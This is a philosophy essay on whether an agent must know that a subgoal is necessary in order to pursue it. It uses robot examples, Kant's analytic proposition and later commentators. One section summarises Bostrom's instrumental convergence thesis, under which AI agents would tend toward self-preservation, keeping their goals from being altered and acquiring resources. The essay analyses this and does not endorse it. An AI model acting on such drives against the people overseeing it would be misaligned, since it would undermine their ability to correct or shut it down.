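# Whether pursuing a goal requires knowing that a subgoal is necessary for it

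## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning from an end, which an agent pursues for its own sake, to the means of reaching it. A means that the agent sets out to achieve along the way is a subgoal. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call the end a final goal and the subgoal an instrumental goal. Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that whoever wills an end also wills the means he knows to be indispensable to it. Some two centuries later, people who study artificial agents began to predict that agents with very different ends would mostly pursue the same few subgoals, including staying in operation. Kant's claim covers only means the agent knows to be indispensable, while the prediction, at least on its face, has no such condition. Both therefore raise the question of whether an agent has to know that a subgoal is necessary before it will pursue it.

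### Four robots at a charging dock

A delivery robot's only end is to bring a parcel to a certain address. This end is fixed, meaning the robot will not revise it or give it up during the trip. The robot's battery is low, and it can either charge at the depot first or leave at once. Suppose four versions of this robot, in four depots, all charge first.

The *knowing robot* has enough power for three kilometres. The address is five kilometres away, there is no other dock on the route, and nobody else can take the parcel. The robot has read a reliable power gauge, looked up the distance and correctly concluded that it will not deliver the parcel unless it charges.

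The *mistaken robot* has reached the same conclusion by relying on a broken gauge. Its battery would in fact carry it ten kilometres, so it could have delivered the parcel without stopping at the dock.

The *weighing robot* has an old battery and a hilly route. It estimates a 60 percent chance of delivering if it leaves now and a 95 percent chance if it charges first. There is no penalty for lateness, so it charges, even though it has not concluded that charging is necessary.

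The *habit robot* does no such reasoning. Its designers trained it over thousands of trips, rewarding it for each delivery, and the training left it with a rule to go to the dock when the gauge reads below 20 percent. Engineers call a rule that maps an agent's situation to an action a *policy*. Nothing inside the robot represents the fact that charging leads to delivery.

All four robots behave the same way, so an onlooker would have to change something to tell the habit robot from the rest, such as moving the delivery address to the house next door. The other three would work out that they can get there without charging, and leave. The habit robot would still go to the dock, because its gauge still reads 15 percent.

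### Four questions in one

Asking whether pursuit requires knowledge runs together at least four questions, and the robots help to pull them apart.

Does having an end require knowing the means to it? All four robots had the end of delivering the parcel before any of them had looked at a gauge, and only the knowing robot later learned that charging was necessary. The question is about what it takes to have an end, and answering it does not settle what the agent does next.

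Does an agent that pursues an end necessarily pursue the subgoal too? Suppose a fifth robot knows everything the knowing robot knows but still drives straight out of the depot. Ignorance cannot explain its behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a similar human example from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. Either an agent can pursue an end while neglecting a means it knows to be necessary, or the guest did not really intend to live.

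"Requires" can concern what an agent does or what it should do, and "should" is also ambiguous. Many philosophers distinguish what would make an agent's attitudes fit together from what the agent has reason to do. The mistaken robot's attitudes fit together, since it intends to deliver, believes that it must charge, and intends to charge. But on a view that ties reasons to the facts, it had no reason to go to the dock.

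Must the agent represent the subgoal as necessary, or is it enough to represent it as useful? A representation here is an internal state that stands for some fact and guides behaviour because it stands for that fact. The weighing robot represents charging as useful but not as necessary. The habit robot raises the possibility that an agent needs neither representation.

Can an observer predict the subgoal without knowing what the agent represents? This question is about the observer's knowledge, not the agent's. An engineer who knows the distance, the true state of the battery and the robot's goal will correctly expect the knowing robot to charge. She will be wrong about the mistaken robot, whose battery is fine, unless she also learns about its gauge. She can predict the habit robot well by knowing only how its designers trained it. So an observer might predict correctly even when the agent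 knows nothing about its means, but might fail if she knows all the relevant facts except those about the agent's beliefs.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributory means

In ordinary speech a means is often a tool, but philosophers more often use the word for actions, and they count several kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, an action can be a means by causing the end (flicking a switch lights the room), by being part of it (playing one measure is part of playing the sonata), by meeting a precondition (one registers for a conference in order to attend it) or by preventing something that would prevent it (vaccination prevents a disease that would interrupt the school year). Charging is most like the vaccination, because it prevents a dead battery from stopping the robot on the road, though it does not itself move the parcel.

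A necessary condition for something is one without which it does not occur. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the example of air, which is necessary for human life. A **necessary means** is one without which the agent will not reach the end. A **sufficient means** is one that guarantees the end if the agent takes it. Flying may be a sufficient means of getting to Alaska, but it is not necessary, because ships go there too. For the knowing robot, charging is necessary but not sufficient, because a wheel may still come off. A **contributory means** raises the chance of reaching the end, but the agent can do without it. Much of what people do to reach their ends is contributory. For example, they revise for an exam they might have passed anyway, or leave early for a train they would probably have caught.

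Two features of necessary means cause trouble when forgotten. First, whether a means is necessary depends on the situation, including what else is available. If a second dock is added halfway along the route, charging at the depot is no longer necessary, though neither the robot nor its end has changed. Second, a necessary means can be nearly useless. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Accepting is a necessary means to writing the review, but even if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write it. A merely contributory means can help far more. The weighing robot estimates that charging raises its chance of success by 35 percentage points, though it may not need the charge at all.

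### Belief, credence, disposition and knowledge

To **believe** something is to regard it as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers of mind usually use the word in this sense, which does not require conscious attention. People believe that they have heads, for example, without often thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about what believing consists in, and the disagreement matters for machines.

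Representationalists think that someone who believes something has a stored representation of it. They can illustrate this with an imaginary robot that stores, in machine language, a sentence meaning that water is H2O, and retrieves it when somebody asks what water is made of. The representation also has to be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants.

On the traditional dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. A **disposition** is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. If an alien of unknown construction settled in the United States and became a competent tax lawyer, a dispositionalist would say that he had beliefs about filing deadlines, whatever was inside his head.

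If beliefs are stored representations, the habit robot doesn't believe that charging serves delivery, because it stores no such representation. For a dispositionalist, the answer is less clear. At the depot, the robot acts as though charging were necessary. But the dispositions that go with a belief include relying on it in one's plans, drawing its consequences, and showing surprise when it proves false. A robot that still goes to the dock when the delivery address is next door seems to have few of these. A machine with a richer set of habits would be a harder case.

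The habit robot does represent something. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an organism represents a fact when one of its subsystems is in a certain state, and the subsystem's function is to enter that state only if the fact is true. His example was marine bacteria with internal magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them down towards water poor in oxygen, where they do better. He thought that the bacteria represent the direction of safe water but have no beliefs. If we extend his proposal to machines, the habit robot's gauge represents that the battery is low. But the robot doesn't represent the connection between charging and delivering, which is what the four questions are about.

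Believing something outright is also different from being fairly confident of it, and is closer to having settled the matter. A spectator who thinks the home team is the favourite but may well lose does not yet believe outright that it will win. Philosophers call a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1, a **credence**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* (2008) calls the two forms of belief qualitative and quantitative. For example, Sophia may believe that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and she may also be at least twice as confident of that as she is that it will be sunny there tomorrow.

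The weighing robot's estimates, 0.60 and 0.95, are credences about delivery given each of its two options. They also limit how confident it can be that charging is necessary. Call that credence *c*. If charging is necessary, then leaving at once is certain to fail, so the robot can expect success from leaving only to the extent that it thinks charging is not necessary:

P(delivery, if it leaves at once) ≤ 1 − *c*

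The left-hand side is 0.60, so *c* can be at most 0.40. The robot charges even though it puts the probability that it could manage without charging above one half.

**Knowledge** is more demanding than any of these. On the analysis that textbooks treat as traditional, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has adequate justification for believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists accept that each condition is necessary, but almost none still think the three together are enough. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, gave a counterexample. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, takes it for water, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. He had grounds for his belief, but he did not know there was water there because he was right only by luck. Likewise,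 a robot whose gauge stuck last week at a reading that happens to be correct today believes correctly that it must charge, but does not know it.

The condition that matters most here is that knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. Allan Hazlett has argued that "knows" is not factive, since people say things like "the crowd knew the home team would lose" about a match the team then won in the final seconds. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration. If they are right, nobody can know that a means is necessary when it is not. Even if the mistaken robot had ten gauges, all broken in the same way, and was completely certain that it had to charge, it would not know that it had to. So if pursuing a subgoal required knowing it to be necessary, no agent could pursue a subgoal that it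 could do without.

A claim, however, can be true without anyone knowing it. A coin that nobody checks has still landed one way up. Likewise, charging may be necessary for a delivery even if neither the robot nor its makers have worked that out.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The prediction about artificial agents has a standard formulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the instrumental convergence thesis. It concerns "instrumental values", things worth having for what they lead to. He called several of these convergent, by which he meant that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is so across many different final goals and situations. He took it to imply that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five:

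- self-preservation, or still being around later to work towards the end;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals from being altered;
- cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and often more information;
- technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what one values;
- resource acquisition, where the resources include matter, energy, space, time and computing power.

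A robot charging at a dock is a very modest example of resource acquisition, and also of self-preservation if a flat battery would put it out of service.

Bostrom thinks these five are useful for almost any end, but he claims only that they "increase the chances" of success, which makes them contributory means, not necessary ones. He then concludes that agents are likely to pursue them, because he expects agents to recognize what would help. He thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the instrumental values they confront, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This account fits the knowing robot and the weighing robot but not the habit robot, which recognizes nothing about why it charges. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, while defending a separate thesis about intelligence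 and final goals, Bostrom allows that there might be a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to what humans call beliefs and desires.

He claims that an observer may be able to foresee some of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. The observer can foresee that the agent will pursue the convergent values, but not the particular actions it will take to do so, since it may find methods that would not occur to a human being.

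### Four possible answers

There are four main views on what internal state an agent needs to pursue a subgoal. On the knowledge view, the agent must know that the subgoal is necessary for its goal. On the belief view, it must believe this, but the belief may be false. On the credence view, the agent needs only some confidence that the subgoal makes the goal more likely. On the no-representation view, the agent needs no internal state that connects the subgoal with the goal, and a learned rule is enough.

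Roughly, only the knowing robot counts as pursuing the subgoal under the knowledge view. The belief view adds the mistaken robot, the credence view adds the weighing robot, and the no-representation view includes all four. Nobody disputes that all four robots charge. But a defender of a stricter view can reply that the habit robot merely ends up at the dock, and that pursuing a subgoal means going after it *because* it serves the end. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "pursue" and partly about what agents will do. How we define the word doesn't affect whether the robot reaches the dock.

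## Kant on willing an end and knowing the means

Kant's word for pursuing an end is "willing", and he means more by it than wanting. Early in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he describes a good will as the summoning up of every means in our control, as opposed to "a mere wish". Later he defines a will as the capacity to act on the representation of laws. He thinks only rational beings have that capacity, while everything else in nature just works according to laws. The habit robot represents no connection between charging and delivery, so by this definition it probably doesn't will anything, and Kant's claim about ends and means would not apply to it.

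### The proposition and its conditions

Kant makes the claim while explaining imperatives. For him an imperative is the formula of a command of reason, expressed with the word "ought". Human beings need imperatives because they don't always do something just because they see that it would be good, whereas a divine will would do what is good without any command. A *categorical* imperative presents an action as necessary in itself. A *hypothetical* imperative presents it as necessary for something else that one wills or might will, whether or not that thing is worth having. Kant counts a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him as equally good as instructions, since each set achieves its aim perfectly.

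Kant then asks how imperatives can bind a will. He thinks this hardly needs discussion for skills like the doctor's, because whoever wills an end also wills "the means that are indispensably necessary to it that are in his control". This covers the knowing robot's charging, but not that of the weighing robot, which charges only to improve its chances. It also wouldn't cover charging at a depot where the dock was out of order. Kant adds a proviso in brackets, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions", and much of the scholarly dispute is about what he meant by it.

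Kant calls the proposition analytic. A statement is analytic, in his sense, if the concept of its subject already contains the concept of its predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". A synthetic statement adds something that the subject concept doesn't contain. So Kant is claiming that the concept of willing an end already contains the use of means. His reason is that to will an object is to think of it as one's own effect, and so to think of oneself as its cause. A gardener who hopes for rain doesn't think of himself as its cause, but if he wills that the soil be wet by evening, he already thinks of himself as doing something to wet it.

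Someone who wills an end need not know which means it requires, and nobody can find this out by analysing the end. Kant's example is from geometry. To divide a line into two equal parts "in accordance with a secure principle", one draws arcs of equal radius from its endpoints and joins the two points where they cross. The concept of half a line contains no arcs, so a pupil has to learn the construction from geometry, which for Kant consists of synthetic propositions. Only a conditional is analytic: "if I know that the specified effect can occur only through such an action", and I completely will the effect, then I also will the action. (Other translations have "when I know".) Kant reasons that representing something as an effect I can produce in a certain way is "entirely the same" as representing myself acting in that way.

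Suppose a pupil wants to halve a line but hasn't been taught that she must draw intersecting arcs to do it. She wills the halving but not the arcs. After the lesson she wills the arcs too, and Kant thinks she needs nothing besides the lesson to do so. His conditional applies when she knows that drawing the arcs is the only way to halve the line. If she also knows that she can halve it by folding the paper, the conditional leaves open whether she will draw them.

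### Willing whatever is necessary

The philosopher Wooram Lee, in the journal *Ergo* in 2018, based his interpretation of the whole proposition on this knowledge clause, which he thinks other commentators have mostly overlooked. Lee takes Kant to be describing what it is to will an end rather than saying what people ought to do.

His argument uses an ambiguity in sentences about what people want or will. Suppose a patient wants to see the doctor on duty, who happens to be Dr Lindqvist. If she wants to see whoever is on duty, philosophers call her desire *de dicto*. If she wants to see Dr Lindqvist in particular, they call it *de re*. She can have the first desire without ever having heard of Dr Lindqvist.

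The sentence "she wills the necessary means" has the same two senses. According to Lee, anyone who wills an end also wills, de dicto, to do whatever is necessary for it, even if she has no idea what that is. She may still fail to will the necessary action de re, because she is ignorant of it or mistaken about it. Once she knows which action is necessary, this knowledge and her will to do whatever is necessary together amount to willing that action.

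Before the knowing robot reads its gauge, it wills to deliver the parcel, so it wills to do whatever delivery requires, but it does not yet will to charge. Once it reads the gauge, looks up the distance, and learns that delivery requires charging, it wills to charge. On Lee's reading, this takes no further decision and no further principle such as "take the means to your ends".

The robot that knows all this and drives straight out of the depot therefore hasn't broken any rule of instrumental reasoning. Lee would say it isn't willing delivery. The same goes for Broome's hotel guest on the window sill, who may wish very much to live but doesn't will it.

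Lee takes the proviso about reason's decisive influence to refer to conditions in which the agent fully knows the means. He cites the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant gives reason the role of judging how means are related to ends. If reason has that role, then ignorance of the means is one way for reason to lose its influence over what someone does.

Lee writes mostly about knowledge, but at the end of his paper he sums up Kant's view as the claim that people will what they *believe* to be the necessary means. His account seems to work just as well with beliefs. The mistaken robot wills to do whatever delivery requires, believes that it requires charging, and so wills to charge. But charging isn't a necessary means, since the robot could have delivered the parcel without stopping. Kant's proposition is about means that are actually necessary, which explains why the agent has to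 be right. It's less clear why the agent also needs knowledge. The robot whose stuck gauge happens to be right doesn't know that charging is necessary, but it still wills to charge, and charging is in fact necessary.

### The case for reading it as a requirement

Most commentators instead take Kant's proposition to express a requirement, that whoever wills an end *ought* to will the necessary means. Lee traces this reading back at least to H. J. Paton's 1947 book on the categorical imperative. Paton thought that a rational agent would necessarily will the means as far as reason had decisive influence over his actions. He argued that reason has no such influence over us, so the same principle takes the form of an "ought" for us.

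Much supports this reading. The proviso is about reason's influence on *actions*, which would be an odd way to refer to someone's knowledge of geometry. When Kant repeats the proposition a page later, he changes the bracket to "necessarily in accord with reason", which also sounds like a standard that people may fall short of. He is also trying to explain imperatives, which he thinks apply only to a will that doesn't always do what it should. Paton and later Thomas Hill pointed out that if nobody could will an end and knowingly omit the means, an imperative to take the means would apply to nobody. People do seem to fail in this way, as when someone has the end of building muscle, knows that this takes exercise, and stays in bed.

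Korsgaard (2008) has examined such cases most fully, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997. She asks why we are bound to take the means to our ends, and answers that the requirement must come from the agent's own autonomy. She accepts that the agent has to know about the means. A person who wills to be healthy doesn't necessarily will to exercise, she writes, because "he must also know that exercise is the cause of health". But she denies that knowledge is enough. Terror, idleness, shyness or depression can stop someone from willing a means he knows is necessary, even though he still wills the end. In an earlier paper she called this "true irrationality", and she thinks any theory of instrumental reason has to allow for it.

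Lee and Korsgaard agree that an agent who wills an end may fail to will the means through ignorance. They disagree about whether anything besides ignorance or error can cause this failure. For example, suppose an engineer is sure that a delivery robot knows it must charge, and she sees it leave without charging. On Lee's reading, she can infer that the robot doesn't will the delivery. On Korsgaard's reading, the robot may still have that end, and something may be preventing it from acting accordingly.

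Korsgaard's position is hard to hold because she also wants Kant's proposition to be analytic. Camillia Kong, in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), quotes her as writing that if you do not follow the principle, "you are not willing the end at all". This is very close to Lee's view, and it seems to rule out the terrified person who still wills the end.

Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, suggests a way to make Korsgaard's view consistent. A person can believe that John is a bachelor without believing that he is unmarried. This is a kind of contradiction, but it is a possible state of mind, whereas a married bachelor is impossible. Perhaps Korsgaard thinks that someone who wills an end but not the means is in a similar state, because *what* he wills includes the means even though he doesn't will them. Schroeder finds the idea intriguing but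 doesn't think that it fits the text. It may well be irrational to believe that John is a bachelor and not that he is unmarried, but showing this requires an analysis of rationality as well as of "bachelor", whereas Kant says that his proposition is analytic "as far as volition is concerned".

Kong objects that Korsgaard has analysed rational agency when she should have analysed willing an end. Kong also traces the authority of hypothetical imperatives partly to the standards of good theoretical cognition, by which we judge whether someone has got the facts right. On that view, a person who chooses useless means because he misjudges the world goes wrong partly as a knower, which is close to Lee's account of the bracket.

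Korsgaard (2024) argues in *How We Can Be Free* that Kant made a mistake about hypothetical imperatives. The principle that one must take the means to one's ends binds all rational beings whatever ends they have, she argues, so it is not itself hypothetical. She thinks that conforming to it is part of what makes something an action. If she is right, Kant was wrong to find these imperatives so much easier to explain than moral ones.

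### What the "ought" applies to

If Kant did mean a requirement, there are two ways of stating it, and Schroeder argues that only one of them fits the *Groundwork*. They differ in how much of the sentence the "ought" governs:

- *Wide scope:* everyone ought to be such that, if they will an end, they take the necessary means to it.
- *Consequent scope:* if someone wills an end, then they ought to take the necessary means to it.

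On the wide-scope version, a person can comply by giving up the end. Hill read Kant this way and summed up the requirement as taking the necessary means or else giving up the end. Kant's remark that "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim" fits the consequent-scope version equally well, since on that version the "ought" no longer applies to a person who gives up the end.

Schroeder argues for consequent scope mainly from Kant's claim to extract the imperative from the concept of willing an end. The wide-scope requirement applies to every agent, including those who don't have the end, so Kant would have had to analyse the concept of an agent to show that it was analytic. A requirement that binds everyone regardless of their ends would also be categorical in Kant's sense, and Kant thinks categorical imperatives are the ones that analysis cannot explain.

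A well-known drawback of consequent scope is that it seems to yield bad advice. If someone wills to rob a bank at gunpoint, it follows that he ought to bring a gun. Schroeder replies that, in the sense that matters here, Kant doesn't think anyone can will an end that fails the test of the categorical imperative. Lee answers with a case in which there is nothing wrong with the end. A parent sets out to get a child's favourite toy for her birthday. Unknown to the parent, the toy is out of stock everywhere, and the only way to get one is to steal it from somebody who has it. The consequent-scope requirement then implies that the parent ought to steal the toy.

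It seems to me a weakness of Lee's example that it works only because the requirement makes no mention of what the parent knows.

Kant's sentence about the line mentions knowledge. If the requirement applies only to agents who know that a means is necessary, the parent isn't obliged to steal until he learns that stealing is the only way to get the toy. Once he learns this, he can no longer permissibly will to get the toy, so the requirement no longer applies.

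Newton, in *The Analytic Proposition Underlying Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2017), asks how much Kant's analysis could establish and distinguishes three readings. The first treats the proposition as a theoretical statement about what an ideal agent is like. Newton rejects it because Kant is concerned with the concept "I will", which an agent applies to himself in the first person. On the second, Kant derives actual imperatives from the concept of willing an end. Newton rejects this too, because deriving an imperative from an act of willing takes synthesis, not analysis. On the remaining reading, analysing "my willing an end" shows only that hypothetical imperatives are *possible*. This fits the geometry example, where the pupil can tell by analysing her own willing that some action will be called for, but needs geometry to know that she must draw arcs.

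### Lee's reply to Korsgaard

Lee has to explain how there can be imperatives if nobody can knowingly omit the means to an end he wills. He answers that a hypothetical imperative is essentially a factual statement about what an end requires. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant calls rules of skill "only theoretical principles", and his example is that someone who would like to eat bread needs to construct a mill. Such facts guide people because people have ends and don't always know what those ends require. A man who is set on having bread and learns that he needs a mill will start building one, but he might have done something useless if nobody had told him.

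Besides ignorance, Kant seems to mention another kind of failure. He writes that people don't always do what is good, partly because they don't know that it is good, and partly because even if they did know, their maxims (the principles they act on) could still be contrary to "the objective principles of a practical reason". Lee argues that this second failure is immorality, though it looks like Korsgaard's true irrationality. By objective principles Kant means laws that hold for all rational beings whatever they want, and he says explicitly that only the categorical imperative is such a law. Someone who knowingly lies for profit acts against an objective principle, but he may still be taking effective means to his end.

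Lee thinks Kant would attribute even the behavior of people who knowingly ruin their own happiness to ignorance. Kant says that it would be foolish to command people to seek happiness, since they unavoidably want it already, and that the only useful thing to give them is the measures for getting it. On Lee's interpretation, people who knew how to reconcile their various desires would take those measures willingly.

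The textual argument isn't decisive. Kant's remark about the two kinds of failure comes just after he distinguishes hypothetical from categorical imperatives, and it concerns "the imperative" in general. He turns to hypothetical imperatives in the next sentence. A reader with no theory to defend would probably take the remark to cover both kinds of imperative.

Lee also argues that the possibility of true irrationality is less obvious than it seems. Willing something, unlike merely wanting it, means committing oneself to bringing it about. A sudden urge for a cigarette involves no commitment to smoking, and a person can hope that nobody will suffer from poverty without being ready to do anything about it. Lee then compares two speakers. One says that he wants to build muscle and knows it takes exercise, but is too lazy, which is easy to understand. The other says that he *shall* build muscle,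 that he knows this takes exercise, that he won't exercise because he doesn't feel like it, and that he shall build muscle all the same. It is hard to say what this person's attitude to building muscle is, but it doesn't seem to be willing. Lee adds that a person can still *judge* that he ought to build muscle and fail to will the exercise, so Lee's reading leaves room for one familiar kind of weakness. He says that these points are only defensive and do not prove that true irrationality is impossible.

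Unlike these speakers, the people in Korsgaard's cases are not calm. Suppose a woman with a bad tooth knows that she will have no relief until a dentist pulls it. She makes an appointment, arranges time off work, and then runs away from the waiting room in terror. It would be strange to say that she had merely wished to be rid of the toothache. Lee could say that she willed it until she ran, while Korsgaard would say that she willed it throughout. Kant's wording may allow for something in between, since his conditional is about a person who *completely* wills the effect. If willing comes in degrees, the woman may have willed the end incompletely, in which case she is not a counterexample to what he wrote.

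### Why nobody knows what happiness requires

Happiness is a difficult case for Kant because he thinks all human beings aim at it by natural necessity, yet nobody knows the means to it. He says that if anyone could specify those means with certainty, the imperative to take them would be just as analytic as an imperative of skill.

Kant argues that people who want happiness can't say what they really want. Happiness requires a maximum of well-being now and in every future condition, but they have only experience to go on. A man who wills wealth may bring worry, envy and harassment on himself. If he wills knowledge and insight, he may only see more clearly the evils he can't avoid. A long life might be miserable. Even health is doubtful, because physical discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed. He would have to be omniscient to determine with certainty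 what would make him happy.

Kant concludes that prudence can offer only counsels, not commands. We know from experience that diet, frugality, politeness and restraint promote well-being on average, so it is sensible to practice them, but he can't present any of them as necessary. In Lee's terms, everyone wills, de dicto, to do whatever happiness requires, but hardly anyone can get from this to willing a particular means because it is indispensable. Kant evidently thinks that people who diet and save do so for the sake of happiness, and he doesn't require them to know that happiness is impossible otherwise. So his knowledge condition applies only to the link he calls analytic, where willing the end guarantees willing the means, and not to pursuing subgoals in general.

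Kant's list of things that might bring happiness is close to Bostrom's list of convergent values. Wealth corresponds to resources, a long life to self-preservation, and insight to cognitive enhancement. Bostrom claims only that such things raise the chances of success, which is compatible with Kant's view that nobody can be certain they will help. Kant's doubts also depend on the vagueness of happiness. A robot delivering a parcel to a particular address knows exactly what would count as success, though it may not know how to achieve it.

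Elsewhere Kant more readily describes people as willing all-purpose means. He observes that parents have their children learn many things because they can't tell which ends the children will later have. And in discussing a comfortable man who neglects his talents, he claims that a rational being "necessarily wills" the development of all his faculties because they are useful for all sorts of possible aims. Faculties can be useful without being indispensable, and the man doesn't yet know what his aims will be. However, Kant makes this claim in a moral argument about duties to oneself and doesn't derive it from the proposition about ends and means.

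### A formal logic without a symbol for knowledge

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) turns part of Kant's theory into a logic that a machine could use to judge actions. Olson calls it FULL, after the Formula of the Universal Law, Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims that one can also will as universal laws. A maxim in FULL consists of an action and a purpose. To test a maxim, one supposes that the agent wills it and also wills that everyone with the same purpose act the same way, then checks whether a contradiction follows.

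The logic writes "agent *a* wills that φ" as Wills(*a*, φ). One of its rules closes willing under entailment:

From φ → ψ, infer Wills(*a*, φ) → Wills(*a*, ψ)

If φ entails ψ, then whoever wills φ also wills ψ. Olson explains the rule by saying that an agent cannot be committed to achieving some state of affairs, *know* what it entails, and not be committed to that as well. This is nearly Kant's knowledge condition, but it appears only in the explanation. FULL has symbols for doing, willing, causing and acting for a purpose, but none for knowing or believing. In the first worked example, a woman called Karli makes a false promise to get money for travel, and Olson says that one must assume she has common sense and causal knowledge of her world. These facts are then listed as statements about the world, but the formal proof does not represent Karli's knowledge of them.

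The omission changes which agents count as willing the means. Let *D* be the robot's delivering the parcel and *C* its charging. In the knowing robot's depot, *D* → *C* is true because the robot will not deliver the parcel without charging. By the rule, a robot there that wills *D* also wills *C*, even before it looks at the gauge and even if it never does. In the mistaken robot's depot, *D* → *C* is false, so the rule gives no reason to expect that robot to will *C*, although it does. FULL thus attributes the necessary means to every agent de re, whether or not the agent knows what they are, while Kant and Lee attribute them only to agents who know.

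The rule also does not distinguish means from side effects. If every delivery wears down the tyres, the rule implies that a robot that wills delivery also wills worn tyres. The arrow causes a technical difficulty because Olson's proofs use it as the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. While the parcel is still on board, *D* is false, so "if *D*, then not *D*" is true, and the rule implies that a robot that wills delivery also wills non-delivery. Another rule of FULL forbids willing both. Olson could avoid this conflict by attaching times to statements, or by applying the closure rule only to general laws.

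The formalization omits the agent's point of view in one more place. Olson writes that someone who acts for a purpose must *take* the action to be a cause of that purpose, but the formal rule requires that the action *be* a cause of it. So according to FULL, a patient who swallows sugar pills to cure an infection does not swallow them for that purpose, because sugar pills don't cure infections.

Olson adds a rule that is closer to the question of self-preservation:

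Wills(*a*, φ) → Alive(*a*)

An agent has to be alive to will anything. By the closure rule, then, Karli wills to be alive whenever she wills to act on a maxim. Olson uses this to show that Karli may not adopt the maxim of never helping others. Nobody survives without some help, so if she wills that everyone follow her maxim, she wills a world in which she is dead.

The rule makes being alive a condition of willing, not a means to what the agent wills, so the argument only appears to prove that every agent with a purpose wills its own survival, even if it has never thought about it. A woman who writes a testament leaving her house to a hospital must be alive to write it, but the hospital gets the house only after she dies. FULL does not record times, so its rules imply that she wills both to be alive and not to be alive, and that writing the testament is impermissible.

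## Whether belief is enough without knowledge

Olson's logic gives the wrong result for the mistaken robot because it cannot express what the robot believes. Most philosophers who now write about ends and means begin with belief. On a view common since the work of John Broome and Michael Bratman, an agent has gone wrong if she intends an end, believes (truly or falsely) that she must intend some means to reach it, and doesn't intend that means.

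An example of Broome's, which Brunero (2005) discusses at length in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, helps to explain why. Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that he has to borrow money to do so, and he concludes by intending to borrow it. Broome thinks this reasoning is correct because of a logical relation between what Chris intends and what he believes. "Chris will buy a boat" and "borrowing money is a necessary means to Chris's buying a boat" together imply that Chris will borrow money. A bystander who believed the first two statements would be right to infer the third. Because Chris begins with an intention, he ends with an intention and not only a belief.

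But a valid argument can have a false premise. If an aunt has left Chris enough money for the boat and he hasn't yet opened the lawyer's letter, he has still reasoned correctly even though he doesn't need a loan. Brunero cites statements of the resulting requirement, or of the irrationality it rules out, by Kieran Setiya, Bratman, Broome, Benjamin Kiesewetter, Errol Lord and Alex Worsnip. They disagree about why anyone should comply with it.

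### The exact requirement

Philosophers call the requirement means-end coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that a person violates some requirement if, at a time *t*, all of the following are true of her:

- she intends to do E;
- she believes that she will do E only if she intends, at *t*, to do M;
- she does not intend to do M.

The belief is about her own intention as well as M. Suppose a dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes she can't do it without causing pain. She doesn't have to intend the pain, because she expects to cause it whether or not she intends it. But she does have to intend to use her instruments, because she doesn't expect to use them unless she intends to.

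Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, repeats two more of Broome's examples. In the first, a traveller who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow has to be awake at six, but he needn't intend to wake up then, because a neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning. Restricting the requirement to things that the agent does would handle this example, since waking up isn't an action, but it wouldn't handle the second, which Broome took from Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine and foresees that the dose will kill her. He also intends to admit somebody new, but the hospital is full, so he believes that he can do this only by killing a patient who is already there. Killing a patient is something he does, yet he can coherently have no intention to kill anyone, because he believes that the morphine will kill a patient anyway.

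The same point resolves the case of the worn tyres in Olson's logic. A robot that believes every delivery wears down its tyres expects the wear even if it doesn't intend it, so it can coherently intend the delivery alone.

The person must also believe that she has to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student intends to earn the degree, and she believes that after finishing her dissertation she'll have to intend to submit the final paperwork. It isn't clear that she is incoherent if she lacks that intention today, because she may trust herself to form it later. Another student knows that she forgets such things and expects to miss the deadline unless she commits herself now. She does need the intention today, even though both students must submit the same paperwork. Joseph Raz noted that, with this restriction, people may rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent.

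A person can lack the required intention without noticing. In Brunero's example, Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study for it, but this slips her mind and she never forms the intention to study. Bratman holds that failing to notice a gap in one's plans is no excuse, so Alice is incoherent. Her case is awkward for Lee's interpretation of Kant, on which someone who wills an end and knows the necessary means also wills the means. Since Alice isn't terrified, depressed or misinformed about the test, Lee would have to say either that she never really willed to pass or that she stopped knowing about the means when it slipped her mind.

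### False beliefs about the means

A driver takes a road because she wants to get to Memphis and believes it is the only road that goes there. The road actually ends at a quarry, and she would turn round if somebody told her so. She can't know that the road is necessary for getting to Memphis, because it isn't. So an agent can pursue something as a means without knowing that it is one.

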